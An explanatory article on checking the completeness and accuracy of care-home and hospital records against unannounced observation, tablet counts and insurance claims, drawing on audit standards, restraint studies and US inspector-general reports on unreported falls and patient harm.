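# Checking institutional records against observed events through unannounced audits

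## What makes a record complete?

Care homes, hospitals and similar institutions keep written records of what their staff do. Regulators, families and courts rely on these records, although the people whose conduct is in question usually wrote them. One way to test a record is to gather separate evidence of what happened over some period, often by arriving without notice, and compare the two. Much of the vocabulary for this comparison comes from financial auditing. Researchers have also recently applied this approach to the logs of AI agents, meaning AI models that carry out tasks by calling tools such as a file editor or an email service.

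A record here is any written or electronic account of events kept by the institution or system whose conduct it describes. In a care home, for example, the medication administration record is the chart on which staff sign for each dose given, refused or withheld. The Care Quality Commission (CQC), which regulates care in England, has told homes that staff should sign it, with the date and time, as soon as possible after the person takes the medicine.

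In a hypothetical evening shift, two observers arrive unannounced, follow the medicines round from start to finish and see staff give 40 doses. The chart for that shift has 42 signed entries for doses given, 36 of which match a dose the observers saw.

Completeness is the share of actual events that appear in the record. Here it is 36 of 40, or 90%, if we treat the doses observers saw as the doses given (staff could have failed to record a dose that the observers also missed). The confirmed share is the share of checkable chart entries that independent evidence supports, here 36 of 42, or 86%. An entry is checkable if the observers would have seen the dose had staff given it. If three of the unmatched entries had been for a room the observers never entered, they would not count, and the confirmed share would be 36 of 39, or 92%.

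Four doses that the observers saw have no entry in the chart. These are omissions. Six entries match no observed dose, so they are unsupported. The totals, 42 signatures and 40 doses, differ by only 6 − 4 = 2 because the two kinds of error largely cancel, which makes the chart look nearly right. The same totals could occur with any number of matches from 40, where the chart is complete but has two extra signatures, down to none, where every dose went unrecorded and every signature is unsupported.

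The errors also cause different harms. If a dose is given but omitted from the chart, a nurse on the next shift may give it again. An unsupported entry may mean that a resident missed a medicine the chart shows as taken.

An unsupported entry may also have an innocent explanation. A nurse may sign before reaching the bed and then find the resident asleep, or sign the wrong person's chart, or the observer may happen to look away. An unsupported entry therefore counts as a fabrication only once somebody knows that its writer invented it. *Patients without records and records without patients* (Kwiatkowska, Shen and colleagues, 2020) describes a case in between, from clinics in rural Anhui, China, where doctors sometimes created an electronic record under a relative's insurance number when the patient had no insurance or had used up the year's allowance. A real consultation then leaves an omission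 under the patient's name and an unsupported entry under the relative's.

### Other things people call completeness

Kwiatkowska and colleagues used "completeness" in the sense above. They watched 1,030 consultations, looked for an electronic record of each, and found 781, a completeness of about 76%. Other health researchers use the word for other quantities, which can differ greatly from this one.

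*Effectiveness of in-service training plus the collaborative improvement strategy*, a Ugandan study of malaria data, defines completeness as the proportion of records in the register with every field filled in. The chart from the evening shift could score 100% on that measure, since all 42 entries might have a name, a dose, a time and a signature. The four missing doses would not lower the score because the measure covers only doses that staff recorded. *Assessing the quality of electronic medical records in academic hospitals*, a study from Iran, counts how many of the entries in a hospital's paper records also appear in its electronic ones. This is a better test of completeness because it finds entries lost between paper and screen. However, the same hospital kept both records, and the comparison cannot detect an event that staff left out of both.

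A record has integrity if nobody has changed it since it was written, which is separate from whether it is complete. If the evening's chart sat untouched in a locked cabinet for ten years, it would still be 90% complete and contain six unsupported entries. An electronic log with a digital seal can also have missing and unsupported entries.

### Occurrence and completeness in auditing

Auditors of company accounts have faced this problem with sales that never took place and debts that nobody entered. Their standard on finding where accounts might be wrong, International Standard on Auditing 315 (ISA 315), uses the term "assertions" for the claims that managers make, often only by implication, when they present accounts as fair. *ISA (NZ) 315 (Revised 2019)*, the edition from New Zealand's External Reporting Board (XRB), defines occurrence as the assertion that "transactions and events that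 have been recorded or disclosed have occurred", and that they pertain to the entity. It defines completeness as the assertion that "all transactions and events that should have been recorded have been recorded".

The standard lists occurrence and completeness separately because auditors use assertions to consider the different ways accounts can be wrong. A fictitious sale is a failure of occurrence only, and an unrecorded debt is a failure of completeness only. Evidence that settles one assertion may be irrelevant to the other. The American standard on audit evidence, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board's *AS 1105*, also separates the two.

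Under this wording, an event must pertain to the entity, which on a medicines chart means that the dose went to that resident and not another. Completeness also covers what "should have been recorded", so nobody can measure it without a rule about what belongs in the record. CQC's rule for care workers who visit people at home is that they should record their support for each medicine on every occasion, including over-the-counter remedies. A provider that thought only prescribed medicines counted might judge its charts complete when an inspector applying CQC's rule would not.

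ISA 315 also treats accuracy as a separate assertion. If a nurse gives 5 milligrams and signs for 10, the chart records a dose that was given, but the amount is wrong. A high completeness figure is therefore weak evidence that the details are right.

Auditors test occurrence and completeness in opposite directions because the two assertions differ. *The audit of assertions*, a student guide from the Association of Chartered Certified Accountants (ACCA), uses sales as its example. To test occurrence, the auditor picks entries in the ledger and goes back to the invoices, dispatch notes and customer orders behind them. To test completeness, the auditor picks customer orders and follows them forward to see whether each one reached the ledger. AccountingTools' *Tracing definition* calls the backward test vouching and the forward test tracing, which are the usual names.

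ACCA tells its students to note the direction of a test, which can decide what the test proves. In one sample question, students must pick the procedure that tests whether a company's list of equipment is complete. One wrong answer is to choose items from the list and look for them on the premises, which shows that the listed machines exist. Going the other way, by choosing machines in the factory and looking them up in the list, would test whether any are missing. So would the answer marked correct, which is to search the repairs and maintenance account for purchases that belonged on the list.

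On the evening shift, an auditor who only vouched the 42 signatures would find the six without a dose but miss the four unsigned doses, and one who only traced the 40 doses would find those four but miss the six. Doing more of the same test would not reveal the errors it misses. XRB's *ISA (NZ) 500 Audit Evidence* (2011) states that if an auditor suspects a company has understated what it owes, testing its recorded debts is not relevant. It says the auditor should instead look at evidence such as later payments, unpaid invoices and suppliers' statements. The standard is due for revision, and the draft, IAASB's *Proposed Revisions for Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026), would put more emphasis on the purpose of each procedure.

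Tracing can miss an event that is absent from the records where it starts. If an auditor starts with customer orders and a clerk never wrote one down, the auditor has no record of that order to trace. The starting point therefore needs to be as close to the event as possible, and preferably outside the control of the people under audit.

### Why closer reading cannot find an omission

A suspicious reader can find reasons to doubt the entries in a medicines chart, such as six signatures in the same minute for residents on different floors, or a dose signed for a man who was in hospital that evening. But Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, gives a short proof that this kind of reading cannot detect omissions. The proof concerns software logs but is easy to restate for a care home.

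Suppose that on one evening staff give 42 doses, all of them prescribed, and sign for all 42. On a second evening they do the same, but also give one resident a sedative that no doctor prescribed, and nobody signs for it. The two charts are identical, so any rule an auditor uses to judge from the chart alone whether every dose given was prescribed must return the same verdict for both evenings. "Supported" would be wrong for the second evening, and "contradicted" would be wrong for the first. A rule that never gives a wrong verdict can therefore only return a third answer, which Zhao calls undecidable. A more experienced auditor or better software would have the same problem.

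The proof assumes that the audited party may omit entries but never invents them. The evening shift's record, with its six unsupported signatures, does not fit this. The argument about omissions does not depend on the assumption, though, and allowing invented entries only makes the auditor's task harder.

Many medicines charts have a box for each scheduled dose, so a missing entry is easy to spot. An empty box shows that somebody failed to write something, but not whether the nurse gave the dose and forgot to sign or never gave it. Zhao treats a similar gap the same way in an invented case about a firm's email agent. No record of approval survives for one message because the server's log for that hour disappeared in a storage migration. Zhao calls the verdict on the message undecidable, since the approval may be missing only from the records, and treats the lost log as a separate finding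 about record-keeping. A chart also has no boxes for unscheduled events, such as a painkiller given on request, a fall or a shove, so failing to record one leaves no visible gap.

One well-attested dose without a signature is enough to show that a chart is incomplete. To establish that a chart is complete, an auditor cannot rely on correct entries, however many there are, and needs evidence from elsewhere that would have shown an unrecorded dose if there had been one.

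### Announced, unannounced and covert checks

People may behave differently because they are being watched or expect to be. This change, called reactivity, affects the value of comparing records with observed events, since staff who know about an audit can alter both the care they give and their record of it.

The work in Anhui was an announced check. Researchers first interviewed clinic directors and doctors, then, with the staff aware of it, accompanied patients through their visits and took notes.

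In an unannounced audit, nobody tells the audited party the date. Staff may know that audits happen, and they usually see the auditor arrive. Inspections of American nursing homes work this way. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Unannounced surveys*, anyone who tells a home the time or date of a standard inspection in advance faces a civil penalty of up to $2,000, adjusted annually. Advance notice would matter for the paperwork as well as the care, because these inspections include an audit of residents' assessments and written care plans (Code of Federal Regulations, 2012).

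Covert observation also hides the observer's presence or purpose. *Assessing the accuracy of administrative data in health information systems* used standardized patients, people trained to present a particular illness, who visited three sites in 2002. The physicians did not know when such a patient would come. Researchers then extracted the diagnoses the physicians had written in the 348 medical records from those visits.

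The observers on the evening shift arrived unannounced, so the home had no chance to prepare. But the staff could see two strangers standing beside the medicines trolley and may have signed more carefully than usual. If so, 90% overstates the home's usual evening rate.

### What counts as independent evidence

An independent record is an account of the same events by someone or something that the audited party does not control. Zhao asks that every record in an audit come with its writer's name, because trust in a record depends on who wrote it and who could have changed it. For a care home, independent records could include an observer's notes, a video recording, a count of the tablets in the cupboard, and records from another organisation, such as a pharmacy. Each can be wrong, or can accurately record something slightly different from what the auditor needs to know.

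Observers see the event itself, and the PCAOB ranks evidence that auditors obtain directly above evidence they obtain indirectly. But the XRB notes that observation covers only the moment when it takes place, and that people may work differently when observed. Observers also get tired and misread labels. Video avoids the problem of fatigue, but footage of a nurse handing over a paper cup rarely shows which tablet was in it.

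A physical count can also hide errors, though less obviously. Suppose that every dose on the shift was one tablet, and that the home's stock fell from 500 to 460. Forty tablets left the cupboard, but staff signed for 42. The discrepancy is again only two, because omissions and unsupported entries cancel out in the total. Counting separately for each resident and each medicine reveals much of what the total hides. Even then, the count shows only that a tablet left the cupboard, and somebody may have dropped it or taken it home.

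Another organisation's record is useful because the home cannot edit it. A pharmacy's list of what it supplied is good evidence of what the home had in stock, but poor evidence of what any resident swallowed. XRB accepts as a general rule that evidence from independent sources outside the organisation is more reliable, but notes important exceptions, such as a source that is independent but not knowledgeable.

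A mismatch between the chart and the observers' notes does not by itself show which is wrong. When two sources disagree, the PCAOB requires the auditor to do whatever further work is needed to resolve the disagreement. For each of the six unsupported entries, that would mean counting the resident's tablets, asking the resident, and checking where the observers were standing at the time written on the chart.

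## How is a record checked against what observers saw?

Auditors who compare a record with observed events should make most of their decisions before they arrive. They have to decide what counts as an event, how long to watch, when to copy the record and how closely an entry must match an observation. If they make these choices after seeing the data, they can unintentionally favor the answer they expect.

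### The event and the time window

Auditors need a rule for what counts as an event, even on a medicines round, where a nurse may leave a tablet beside a sleeping resident. Physical restraint is harder to define. *Physical restraint use among nursing home residents* (Laurin, Voyer and colleagues, 2004) reported observations made in 1992 of 377 residents around Quebec City. Of these residents, 33.7% had a belt, vest, fixed tray table or similar device. The researchers kept a separate count of residents with full-length siderails on both sides of the bed, which came to 62.9%. If an auditor treated siderails as restraints and the home did not, they would disagree about many residents even if staff had recorded everything the home's rule required.

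The time of day also affects what an audit finds. For *Short-term effects of an educational intervention on physical restraint use*, Huizing, Hamers and colleagues (2006) sent observers round five Dutch dementia wards four times in 24 hours. At the start of the study, 57% of residents were under restraint at night, against 32% in the morning, 32% in the afternoon and 39% in the evening. An audit confined to office hours would have missed many of the residents restrained at night.

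The stretch of record that auditors read should cover the same period as the observation, and in Quebec it did not. Observers made three rounds on a single day, but a research assistant then read six months of charts and nursing orders. Of the 127 residents whom observers saw restrained, the records showed a restraint for 95, a completeness of 75%. The records also listed restraints for 49 of the 250 residents on whom observers saw none. Some of those entries may be wrong, but others may describe a belt that staff used at night or in another month. The 32 missing residents are firmer evidence, since a six-month search had every chance of finding them. (The paper gives the records a specificity of 86.3%, which should be the share of unrestrained residents whose records showed no restraint. Its own table puts that share at 201 of 250, or 80.4%.)

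### Ways of observing

In disguised direct observation, an observer follows a nurse on the medicines round and writes down each dose, telling the nurse only part of the reason. Berdot, Sabatier and colleagues (2012), in *Evaluation of drug administration errors in a teaching hospital*, used the method on four wards in Paris. One pharmacist watched 28 nurses over 72 rounds and compared her notes with the doctors' orders straight after each round. She left out emergency drugs and drugs prescribed as needed, and did not follow temporary nurses or work on Sundays. These are serious gaps for a record audit, especially the as-needed doses, because an omitted one leaves no empty box on the chart. The method is also slow, with a typical round lasting over an hour. However, it can catch errors that staff do not notice and so cannot report themselves, as Berdot, Gillaizeau and colleagues (2013) note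 in *Drug Administration Errors in Hospital Inpatients*.

Actors posing as patients can be used where a visible observer would change the consultation. The actor knows which symptoms they described and whether the doctor listened to their chest, and a colleague can later compare this with the notes. But the actor has to remember the visit accurately or carry a recorder, and can only portray illnesses that a healthy person can fake. The method suits clinics much better than care homes, where the actor would have to become a resident.

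An auditor can count tablets to check days when nobody was watching. The *State Operations Manual* from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency responsible for inspecting American nursing homes, gives the example of a medicine that a resident should have taken four times a day for five days, or 20 doses in total. If the supply has fallen by only 18 and nobody can explain the difference, staff may have missed two doses. CMS tells inspectors to use this technique only when the resident's record gives the number of doses received and the exact round on which the medicine started, because both are needed to calculate how many doses should be left.

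An auditor can check a care home's records without visiting by using hospital claims, the bills that hospitals send to insurers. If a hospital bills for treating a resident's broken hip after a fall, the auditor can look for that fall in the home's record. The home plays no part in producing the bill, and one set of claims can cover thousands of homes. But claims reveal only events serious enough for hospital treatment, and the resident may have fallen outside the home, such as while staying with a relative. Claims work for tracing events to the record but hardly at all for vouching for recorded events, because most falls that a home correctly records never lead to a hospital bill.

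Cameras and sensors can run all night, but a sensor usually detects a stand-in for the event, such as a medicine cupboard opening or the weight on a mattress changing. Auditors also need to check the device's clock against the one staff use, since a camera clock that is 20 minutes fast can make accurate entries look wrong. Footage that the home's manager can delete is not an independent record.

### Two copies of the record

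On the evening shift described earlier, the observers would photograph or export the chart on arrival. If that copy already held signatures for the evening round, staff had signed in advance, which might explain some of the six unsupported entries. The auditors would take a second copy after the home's deadline for entries, perhaps at the end of the shift. Comparing the two would show whether anyone had filled gaps in the morning's chart after the auditors arrived. Any entry added after the second copy would be late. It may be true, but it should not count when judging whether the record was complete that night.

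The observers should not share their notes until the second copy exists, since a nurse who learns that a dose is unsigned can sign for it. With an electronic chart, auditors should export both the time the software saved each entry and the time the nurse recorded for the dose.

The people who read the record should not know what the observers saw, and the observers should not have read the record. Otherwise, an observer who expects a tablet at eight o'clock may be too ready to see one in a closed hand, and a reader who knows that the resident got the tablet may accept a smudge as a signature. In the study by Laurin and colleagues, the assistant who read the charts and the researcher who interviewed the nurses did not know the observers' findings, and the nurses did not know at what hours the observers had visited.

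### What counts as a match

Suppose three of the four unsigned doses on the evening shift and three of the six unsupported signatures concern the same residents and medicines, with times 45 minutes apart. If the matching rule allows a difference of 30 minutes, none of them match, and the results stay at 90% completeness and an 86% confirmed share. If it allows an hour, the number of matches rises from 36 to 39, which raises completeness to 98% (39 of 40) and the confirmed share to 93% (39 of 42). The effect is large because each failed match counts as both an omission and an unsupported entry.

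Such rules also vary in research on medication errors, although there they limit the gap between a dose and its scheduled time. In the review by Berdot and colleagues, 49 hospital studies counted timing errors. Of these, 26 allowed 60 minutes, eight allowed 30, and 15 did not state a limit. Where the researchers could calculate a comparable rate, the median share of doses given at the wrong time was 26.9% in studies with the 30-minute limit and 5.4% in those with the 60-minute limit. These studies took place in different hospitals, so the limit may not explain all of the difference.

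A time tolerance is easier to defend if there are reasons for it. Laurin and colleagues accepted a nurse's account of a restraint if it agreed with the observation to within an hour. They allowed half an hour for imprecise recall and another half hour because observers needed about that long to go round a unit. For medicines, the tolerance should also be well below the interval between two doses of the same drug, and each entry should match only one observed dose, so that one signature isn't counted for two doses.

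Some records agree only partly with what was observed. If a nurse gives 5 milligrams and signs for 10, treating the two as unmatched would count one wrong figure as two errors, an omission and an unsupported entry. It is usually better to match on resident, medicine and time, and to report wrong amounts separately. In Quebec, by contrast, the type of restraint also had to agree, so a belt that a nurse remembered as a tray table did not count as a match.

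Auditors must also decide how to count entries that the observer could not check. If a curtain blocked the observer's view, for example, auditors can treat the entry as confirmed, treat it as unsupported or leave it out. The choice should depend partly on how the result will be used, since an accusation against a named nurse needs stronger evidence than a routine quality figure. If there are many doubtful cases, auditors can calculate the result under both a strict and a lenient rule to see how much those cases affect it.

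The formula for the error rate should be in writing. The 2013 review found 23 publications that appeared to divide errors by the number of doses observed. The reviewers wrote to ask, and according to the replies, nine of the 23 had actually divided by all opportunities for error, which also include doses that a doctor ordered but nobody gave.

### Agreement between observers

Two observers who watch the same events independently will sometimes disagree. The simplest measure of their agreement is the percentage of cases in which they record the same thing, but when events are rare, this can be high even if one observer misses all of them. If 5 of 100 residents are under restraint, an observer who writes "none" every time agrees with a perfect observer on 95% of residents.

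Cohen's kappa, the usual remedy, subtracts the agreement that chance would produce. If *p* is the observed agreement and *e* is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each observer reports a restraint, kappa is (*p* − *e*) / (1 − *e*). For the careless observer, *p* and *e* are both 0.95, so kappa is zero. The two research assistants in Quebec agreed 92.7% of the time, with a kappa of 0.86, which implies that they would have agreed a little under 50% of the time by chance.

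Measuring disagreement requires a second observer, but high agreement does not prove that both observers are right, since two people with the same training can misread a label in the same way. Berdot and colleagues used a single pharmacist to avoid differences between observers, which left no way to tell how another pharmacist would have judged the same rounds.

### Hearing the staff's explanation

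Once the second copy is safe and the first matching is done, staff should see the list of mismatches before anyone classifies it. In the tablet-count example, CMS suggests that the resident might have declined the two missing doses or been in hospital. It has inspectors interview staff and read further records before they call a mismatch an error.

When staff explain a mismatch, the auditor should check the explanation too. A refusal should appear on the chart as a refusal, and a hospital stay should appear in the hospital's records. The auditor should keep the original finding beside the revised one, so that a later reader can see how many mismatches were removed because of what staff remembered. Some mismatches will remain unresolved, and forcing the auditor to choose between "error" and "no error" would hide that.

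### The American medication observation

American inspectors, whom CMS calls surveyors, watch medication rounds as part of a nursing home's standard inspection. They follow CMS's *Medication Administration Observation* (form CMS-20056, 2017). CMS's manual for the surveyors' software, the *S and C User Manual* (2026), still includes instructions for entering medication observations.

Surveyors must observe at least 25 opportunities for error. They do not choose residents beforehand, and can watch any resident a nurse is about to give medicine to. The sample should include several staff, different shifts and units, and different forms of medicine, such as tablets, injections and eye drops. If the 25th dose comes partway through one resident's medicines, the surveyor watches the rest and counts them all.

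CMS's *Changes for Sub-Task 5E, Medication Pass Observation Protocol* (2013) describes the procedure most fully. Surveyors stay as neutral and unobtrusive as possible. They copy the medicine's name and strength from the label, and note the amount, the route, the time and whether the nurse charts the dose immediately. They wait until afterwards to compare their notes with the prescriber's orders and check that the medication administration record is accurate and complete.

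The error rate is the number of errors divided by the opportunities for error, meaning doses given plus doses ordered but not given. If a nurse gives 24 doses, one of them at the wrong strength, and forgets a 25th, the rate is 2 in 25, or 8%. CMS has surveyors cite a home whose rate is 5% or more. In the minimum sample of 25, a home passes with one error (4%) but fails with two, so the result depends a good deal on chance. Surveyors also cite a home for any single significant error, which CMS's *State Operations Manual* (2017) defines as one that causes a resident discomfort or jeopardizes their health and safety.

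When a nurse gives a controlled drug, one with a potential for abuse or dependence, the surveyor checks that the number left in the cart matches the home's reconciled records. Under *Tag F755* in CMS's guidance, reconciliation means keeping a running account of controlled drugs from receipt to administration. If the home received 30 tablets and staff have signed for 12, the cart should hold 18. If it holds 17, one tablet is gone without an entry. A count of 18 does not rule out theft, because the balance stays correct if a nurse pockets a tablet and signs for it as given.

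The headline error rate compares the care given with the orders and measures almost nothing about the chart. A nurse who gave 25 correct doses and signed for none of them would have an error rate of 0%. The form has columns for the time, the resident, the room, the medicine, any error, the order and the member of staff, but none for what that person wrote on the chart. Surveyors following the 2013 instructions do consult the chart, so they may well notice missing signatures, but neither document includes a way to calculate a rate from them. An auditor could measure completeness and the confirmed share in the same round by adding a column for the matching chart entry and listing the entries with no observed dose.

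### Restraint rounds in Dutch and German homes

Researchers in the Netherlands and Germany have used restraint rounds to measure how often homes use belts and bed rails, and to test whether staff training reduces that use. The rounds also suit record audits because a restraint often stays in place for hours and an observer can see it from the doorway.

In the Dutch trial by Huizing and colleagues, observers visited each ward on a randomly chosen day. The observers were two nurses, an occupational therapist and a manager, and none of them knew which wards had received the training. *Belt restraint reduction in nursing homes* (Gulpers, Bleijlevens and colleagues, 2010) describes the plan for a larger study of 26 wards in 13 homes. One trained observer would go round in the morning, afternoon, evening and night, recording whether each type of restraint was present for each resident. Staff would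 not know the day in advance, because the researchers feared that belts would be taken off for the visit.

Meyer, Köpke and colleagues (2009), in *Restraint use among nursing home residents*, sent observers to 30 homes in Hamburg at 10 a.m., 3 p.m. and 8 p.m. on one day. They defined a restraint as a device on or near the body that the person cannot control or easily remove, and that deliberately prevents free movement. Bed rails counted if they closed off both sides of the bed, or one side when the other was against a wall. Residents counted as restrained if they had a restraint on any of the three rounds, and 26.2% of the 2,367 residents did. When observers could not tell whether something was a restraint, they asked the nurse in charge. This is sensible when the purpose of a reclining chair is unclear, for example, but it means the home can influence its own result.

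The nurse in charge also knew the date but was told to keep it from ward staff. Köpke, Mühlhauser and colleagues (2012), in *Effect of a Guideline-Based Multicomponent Intervention on Use of Physical Restraints*, kept this arrangement for a trial in 36 homes and acknowledged that the date might have leaked. "Unannounced" in these studies therefore means unannounced to ward staff. The researchers did check whether observers could tell which homes had received the training, which they were not supposed to know. After three months, the observers guessed correctly on 37 of 69 visits (53.6%), about what chance would give.

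Meyer and colleagues also used the method to check a record. For up to a year, nurses in the 30 homes noted every use of bed rails, belts and fixed tables on a special form each shift. At the end, two investigators who had not seen the latest entries made unscheduled visits to six randomly chosen homes and compared what they saw with the forms for 206 residents. They found one belt that staff had not recorded.

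This is a very good result, but the conditions were favourable. The researchers had trained the nurses and visited at least every two months to check the forms. They had also dropped other kinds of restraint from the form, because a pilot study showed that nurses interpreted them differently. They warned that staff might record less in ordinary practice, where a high count might bring penalties.

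Each extra round costs money. For a later trial in 120 German homes, Abraham, Möhler and colleagues (2015, *Implementation of a multicomponent intervention to prevent physical restraints*) cut the rounds from three a day to two, morning and evening, to keep the work feasible. In the evening, observers will find many people already in bed with the rails up, but they would miss a belt that staff use only after lunch.

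### Consent, privacy and the duty to intervene

All the nurses in Paris gave written consent. The hospital treated the work as a quality audit, exempt from ethical approval. The nurses knew that a pharmacist was studying how they gave medicines in order to improve the process, but not the full objectives, which their head nurses and the doctors knew. This is a mild deception, and the nurses could still refuse to be observed. An actor who visits a doctor under a false name deceives far more. Auditors can soften this by asking clinics to agree beforehand that an actor may come at some point in the next few months, so that doctors consent to the practice without learning the date.

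Residents also have a claim to be asked for consent, but many cannot give a considered answer. The Dutch researchers asked the residents' representatives for written consent, and Huizing and colleagues obtained it for 157 of 167 people. Refusals can distort an audit if, for example, families who already distrust the home are more willing to agree. In Germany, the ethics committees and the data protection office let Köpke and colleagues proceed without individual consent, and the heads of the homes signed instead.

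Other safeguards took its place, which Haut, Köpke and colleagues (2009) describe in *Evaluation of an evidence-based guidance on the reduction of physical restraints*, the protocol for that trial. A member of the nursing staff always accompanied the observer and asked each resident's permission before they entered the room. The nurse also held the list that linked code numbers to residents, and the observers never learned their names. But nearly two-thirds of the residents had some cognitive impairment, so a "yes" was often closer to courtesy than to informed consent. The escort is also a drawback for the audit, because a member of staff sees exactly what the observer is checking.

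A hidden camera in a bedroom records people without anyone first asking at the door. It films them undressing and using the commode, and it also films roommates and visitors who are not part of the audit. The case for using one is strongest when there is a specific suspicion of serious harm, the resident or a lawful representative agrees, and no less intrusive method would settle the matter. The case is very weak for checking whether staff sign for paracetamol on time. Laws on covert filming vary by place, and a family's permission may not be enough.

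An observer who sees a nurse about to give the wrong medicine must intervene, even if this affects the data. CMS has surveyors wait until the error is about to happen, so that the nurse has a chance to notice it. The mistake counts as an error if the surveyor has to step in, but not if the nurse catches it first. The surveyor should speak to the nurse away from the resident, such as at the medicine cart, to avoid alarming the resident.

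In Paris, the observing pharmacist intervened three times, over seven drugs, five of which were about to go to the wrong patient. She could not prevent every error, because she saw the doctors' orders only after each round. Withholding the orders keeps an observer's notes unbiased, but it also prevents the observer from recognising some dangers. A second person with the orders and the authority to interrupt would reduce this conflict, but would also mean another stranger on the round.

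An intervention also changes the events under audit. If an auditor stops a nurse from giving the wrong tablet, the nurse gives the right one and signs for it, and the chart is correct because the auditor was there. Auditors should mark such doses and leave them out when they calculate completeness. A hidden camera is worse for the resident, because it may be days after the harm before anyone watches the footage.

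## How many events never reach care records?

The share of events missing from care records varies so much by type of event and record that an average would mean very little. In the German homes where Meyer and colleagues checked restraint forms, staff had missed one belt among 206 residents. In Quebec care homes, nurses left more than 90% of the delirium symptoms they had noticed out of their notes.

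Hardly any of this evidence comes from unannounced observation. Both large American studies compared documents with other documents. Other researchers examined patients by arrangement, interviewed nurses, or watched staff who knew they were being observed. The restraint studies described earlier come closest to an unannounced audit, because ward staff did not know when the observers would come.

### Serious falls in nursing homes

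Staff at American nursing homes must assess each resident on arrival, every 90 days and on departure, using a standard form called the Minimum Data Set. When a resident goes into hospital, staff must record on a discharge assessment how many falls with major injury the resident has had since the last assessment.

The Office of Inspector General at the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG), the department's internal watchdog, checked these forms against hospital bills. Its report *Nursing Homes Failed To Report 43 Percent of Falls With Major Injury* (2025) covers July 2022 to June 2023. Analysts searched claims to Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older and disabled people, for admissions coded as both a fall and a major injury, such as a fracture or a bleed around the brain. They then looked for a discharge assessment dated within a day of the admission. They found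 42,236 falls this way, of which the homes had failed to report 18,369 (43%), so completeness was 57%.

The homes had no control over the claims, but nobody saw the falls, and some of the 43% may be less serious lapses than they sound. The analysts counted a fall as unreported unless the home recorded a fall with *major* injury on the form. A home that sent a resident to hospital with a sore hip, recorded a minor injury and never learned of the fracture would count as having failed to report the fall, though CMS expects homes to correct the form when they find out. The fall could also be in the home's nursing notes, which the analysts did not read.

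The one-day window may have included some falls that happened elsewhere. If a resident went home after a short stay, fell that evening and entered hospital the next morning, the dates would match. Such falls could partly explain why homes left out 54% of falls among residents with stays of up to 100 days, compared with 27% among those with longer stays. They are unlikely to explain the 27%, because few long-stay residents go home.

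Reporting also varied by location. Homes in Washington, DC, left out 64% of the falls, while those in South Dakota left out 21%. Rural homes left out 31%, compared with 48% for homes elsewhere. HHS OIG suggests that some states may train or inspect homes better, which seems plausible, though it did not test this. HHS OIG's *Serious Falls in Nursing Homes* (2026) also cites an earlier, similar comparison, in which agencies that care for people in their own homes failed to report 55% of serious falls accurately.

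### Why the homes with the lowest fall rates reported least

CMS publishes a fall rate for each nursing home on Care Compare, a website meant to help families choose a home. The rate is the percentage of long-stay residents who had a fall with major injury. CMS calculates it from assessments that the homes fill in, so a home that leaves out a fall can improve its published rate.

Suppose two homes each have 100 long-stay residents, and six residents in each home have a serious fall. One home reports five of the falls and gets a published rate of 5%. The other reports two and gets 2%. A family comparing these rates would choose the second home, although serious falls were equally common in both.

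Nationally, homes with published fall rates of 2% or less had left out almost two-thirds of the falls that HHS OIG found in the claims, while homes with rates of 5% or more had left out about one-third. One large home in New York reported three of its 13 serious falls. Its published rate was 1.3%, against a national average of 3.4%, and it had the top overall rating of five stars.

The homes with low rates may not have hidden falls on purpose. Omissions lower a home's rate, so the homes that leave out the largest share of their falls will tend to have the lowest rates, whatever their reasons. This would happen even if all homes were equally careless, because some would miss more falls than others by chance in a given year. Still, the figures show that a low published rate is poor evidence that a home is safe. HHS OIG thinks low rates are more likely to come from missing reports than from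 few falls, but it could not calculate the true rates because the published measure also includes falls that did not lead to a hospital stay paid for by Medicare.

The overall star ratings had almost no relation to how fully homes reported falls. Five-star homes left out 45% of the falls and one-star homes 43%. The fall rate is one of 15 quality measures in the rating, which also depends on staffing and inspections, so leaving out falls would usually change the rating very little.

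In November 2025, CMS issued new specifications for the measure that use hospital claims as well as the homes' assessments, according to HHS OIG. It has also set up audits that compare a sample of assessments with homes' medical records. The claims look like the stronger check for falls, since a home that left a fall off the assessment may have left it out of the medical record too.

### Harm to hospital patients

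Besides patients' medical records, hospitals keep incident reporting systems, in which staff describe things that went wrong. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, published in July 2025, examined how much known harm reached these systems or others that hospitals use to look for it. It began with 299 harm events that reviewers had found by reading the medical records of 770 Medicare patients who left hospital in October 2018.

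The investigators then asked the hospitals about each event. HHS OIG's companion memo, *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025), says that hospitals answered for 266 events. They had captured 94 of them (35%) and had not captured 49%. The investigators could not tell whether hospitals had captured the other 16%, according to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*. Hospitals had captured about 42% of the events whose status was clear.

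This investigation also compared two sets of documents, but the comparison was weaker than the one in the study of falls because the hospitals had written both sets. The result therefore covers only harm that had left some trace in the medical record. The investigators also relied on the hospitals' answers, which arrived in 2023, about five years after the events.

HHS OIG had studied a similar question in *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), which traced harm to Medicare patients discharged from hospital in October 2008. Hospitals responded about 293 events, of which their incident reporting systems had captured 40 (14%). The systems had captured only two of the 18 events that led to death or permanent disability.

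### Did hospitals improve between 2012 and 2025?

The share of events captured rose from 14% to 35% between the two studies, which HHS OIG says suggests improvement. Both studies used national samples of Medicare patients, medical record reviews to find harm, and questions to the hospitals about each event, but they defined a capture slightly differently.

In 2012 the investigators asked whether an incident reporting system had captured the event. In 2025 they accepted "incident reporting or other surveillance systems". The wider definition matters because reviews of medical records had flagged 54% of the 94 events and real-time patient monitoring 40%, according to Fierce Healthcare. At the time of the earlier study, administrators at 18 of the 34 hospitals that HHS OIG interviewed said they already combined such reviews with incident reports, so the wider definition might well have raised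 the 2012 figure.

As a rough calculation, removing the 54% of captured events that record reviews flagged leaves 43, or 16% of the 266 events, barely above the 2012 figure of 14%. This comparison probably understates the improvement, since staff may also have filed incident reports for some of the events that record reviewers flagged, and the earlier investigators accepted some evidence beyond ordinary incident forms, such as infection logs. The true improvement in incident reporting could be anywhere from almost none to quite a lot.

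The improvement looks even larger when comparing the shares of missed events, 86% in 2012 and 49% in 2025. The 2012 figures had no unclear category, so every event that was not captured counted as missed. In 2025, 16% of events were unclear and counted as neither captured nor missed.

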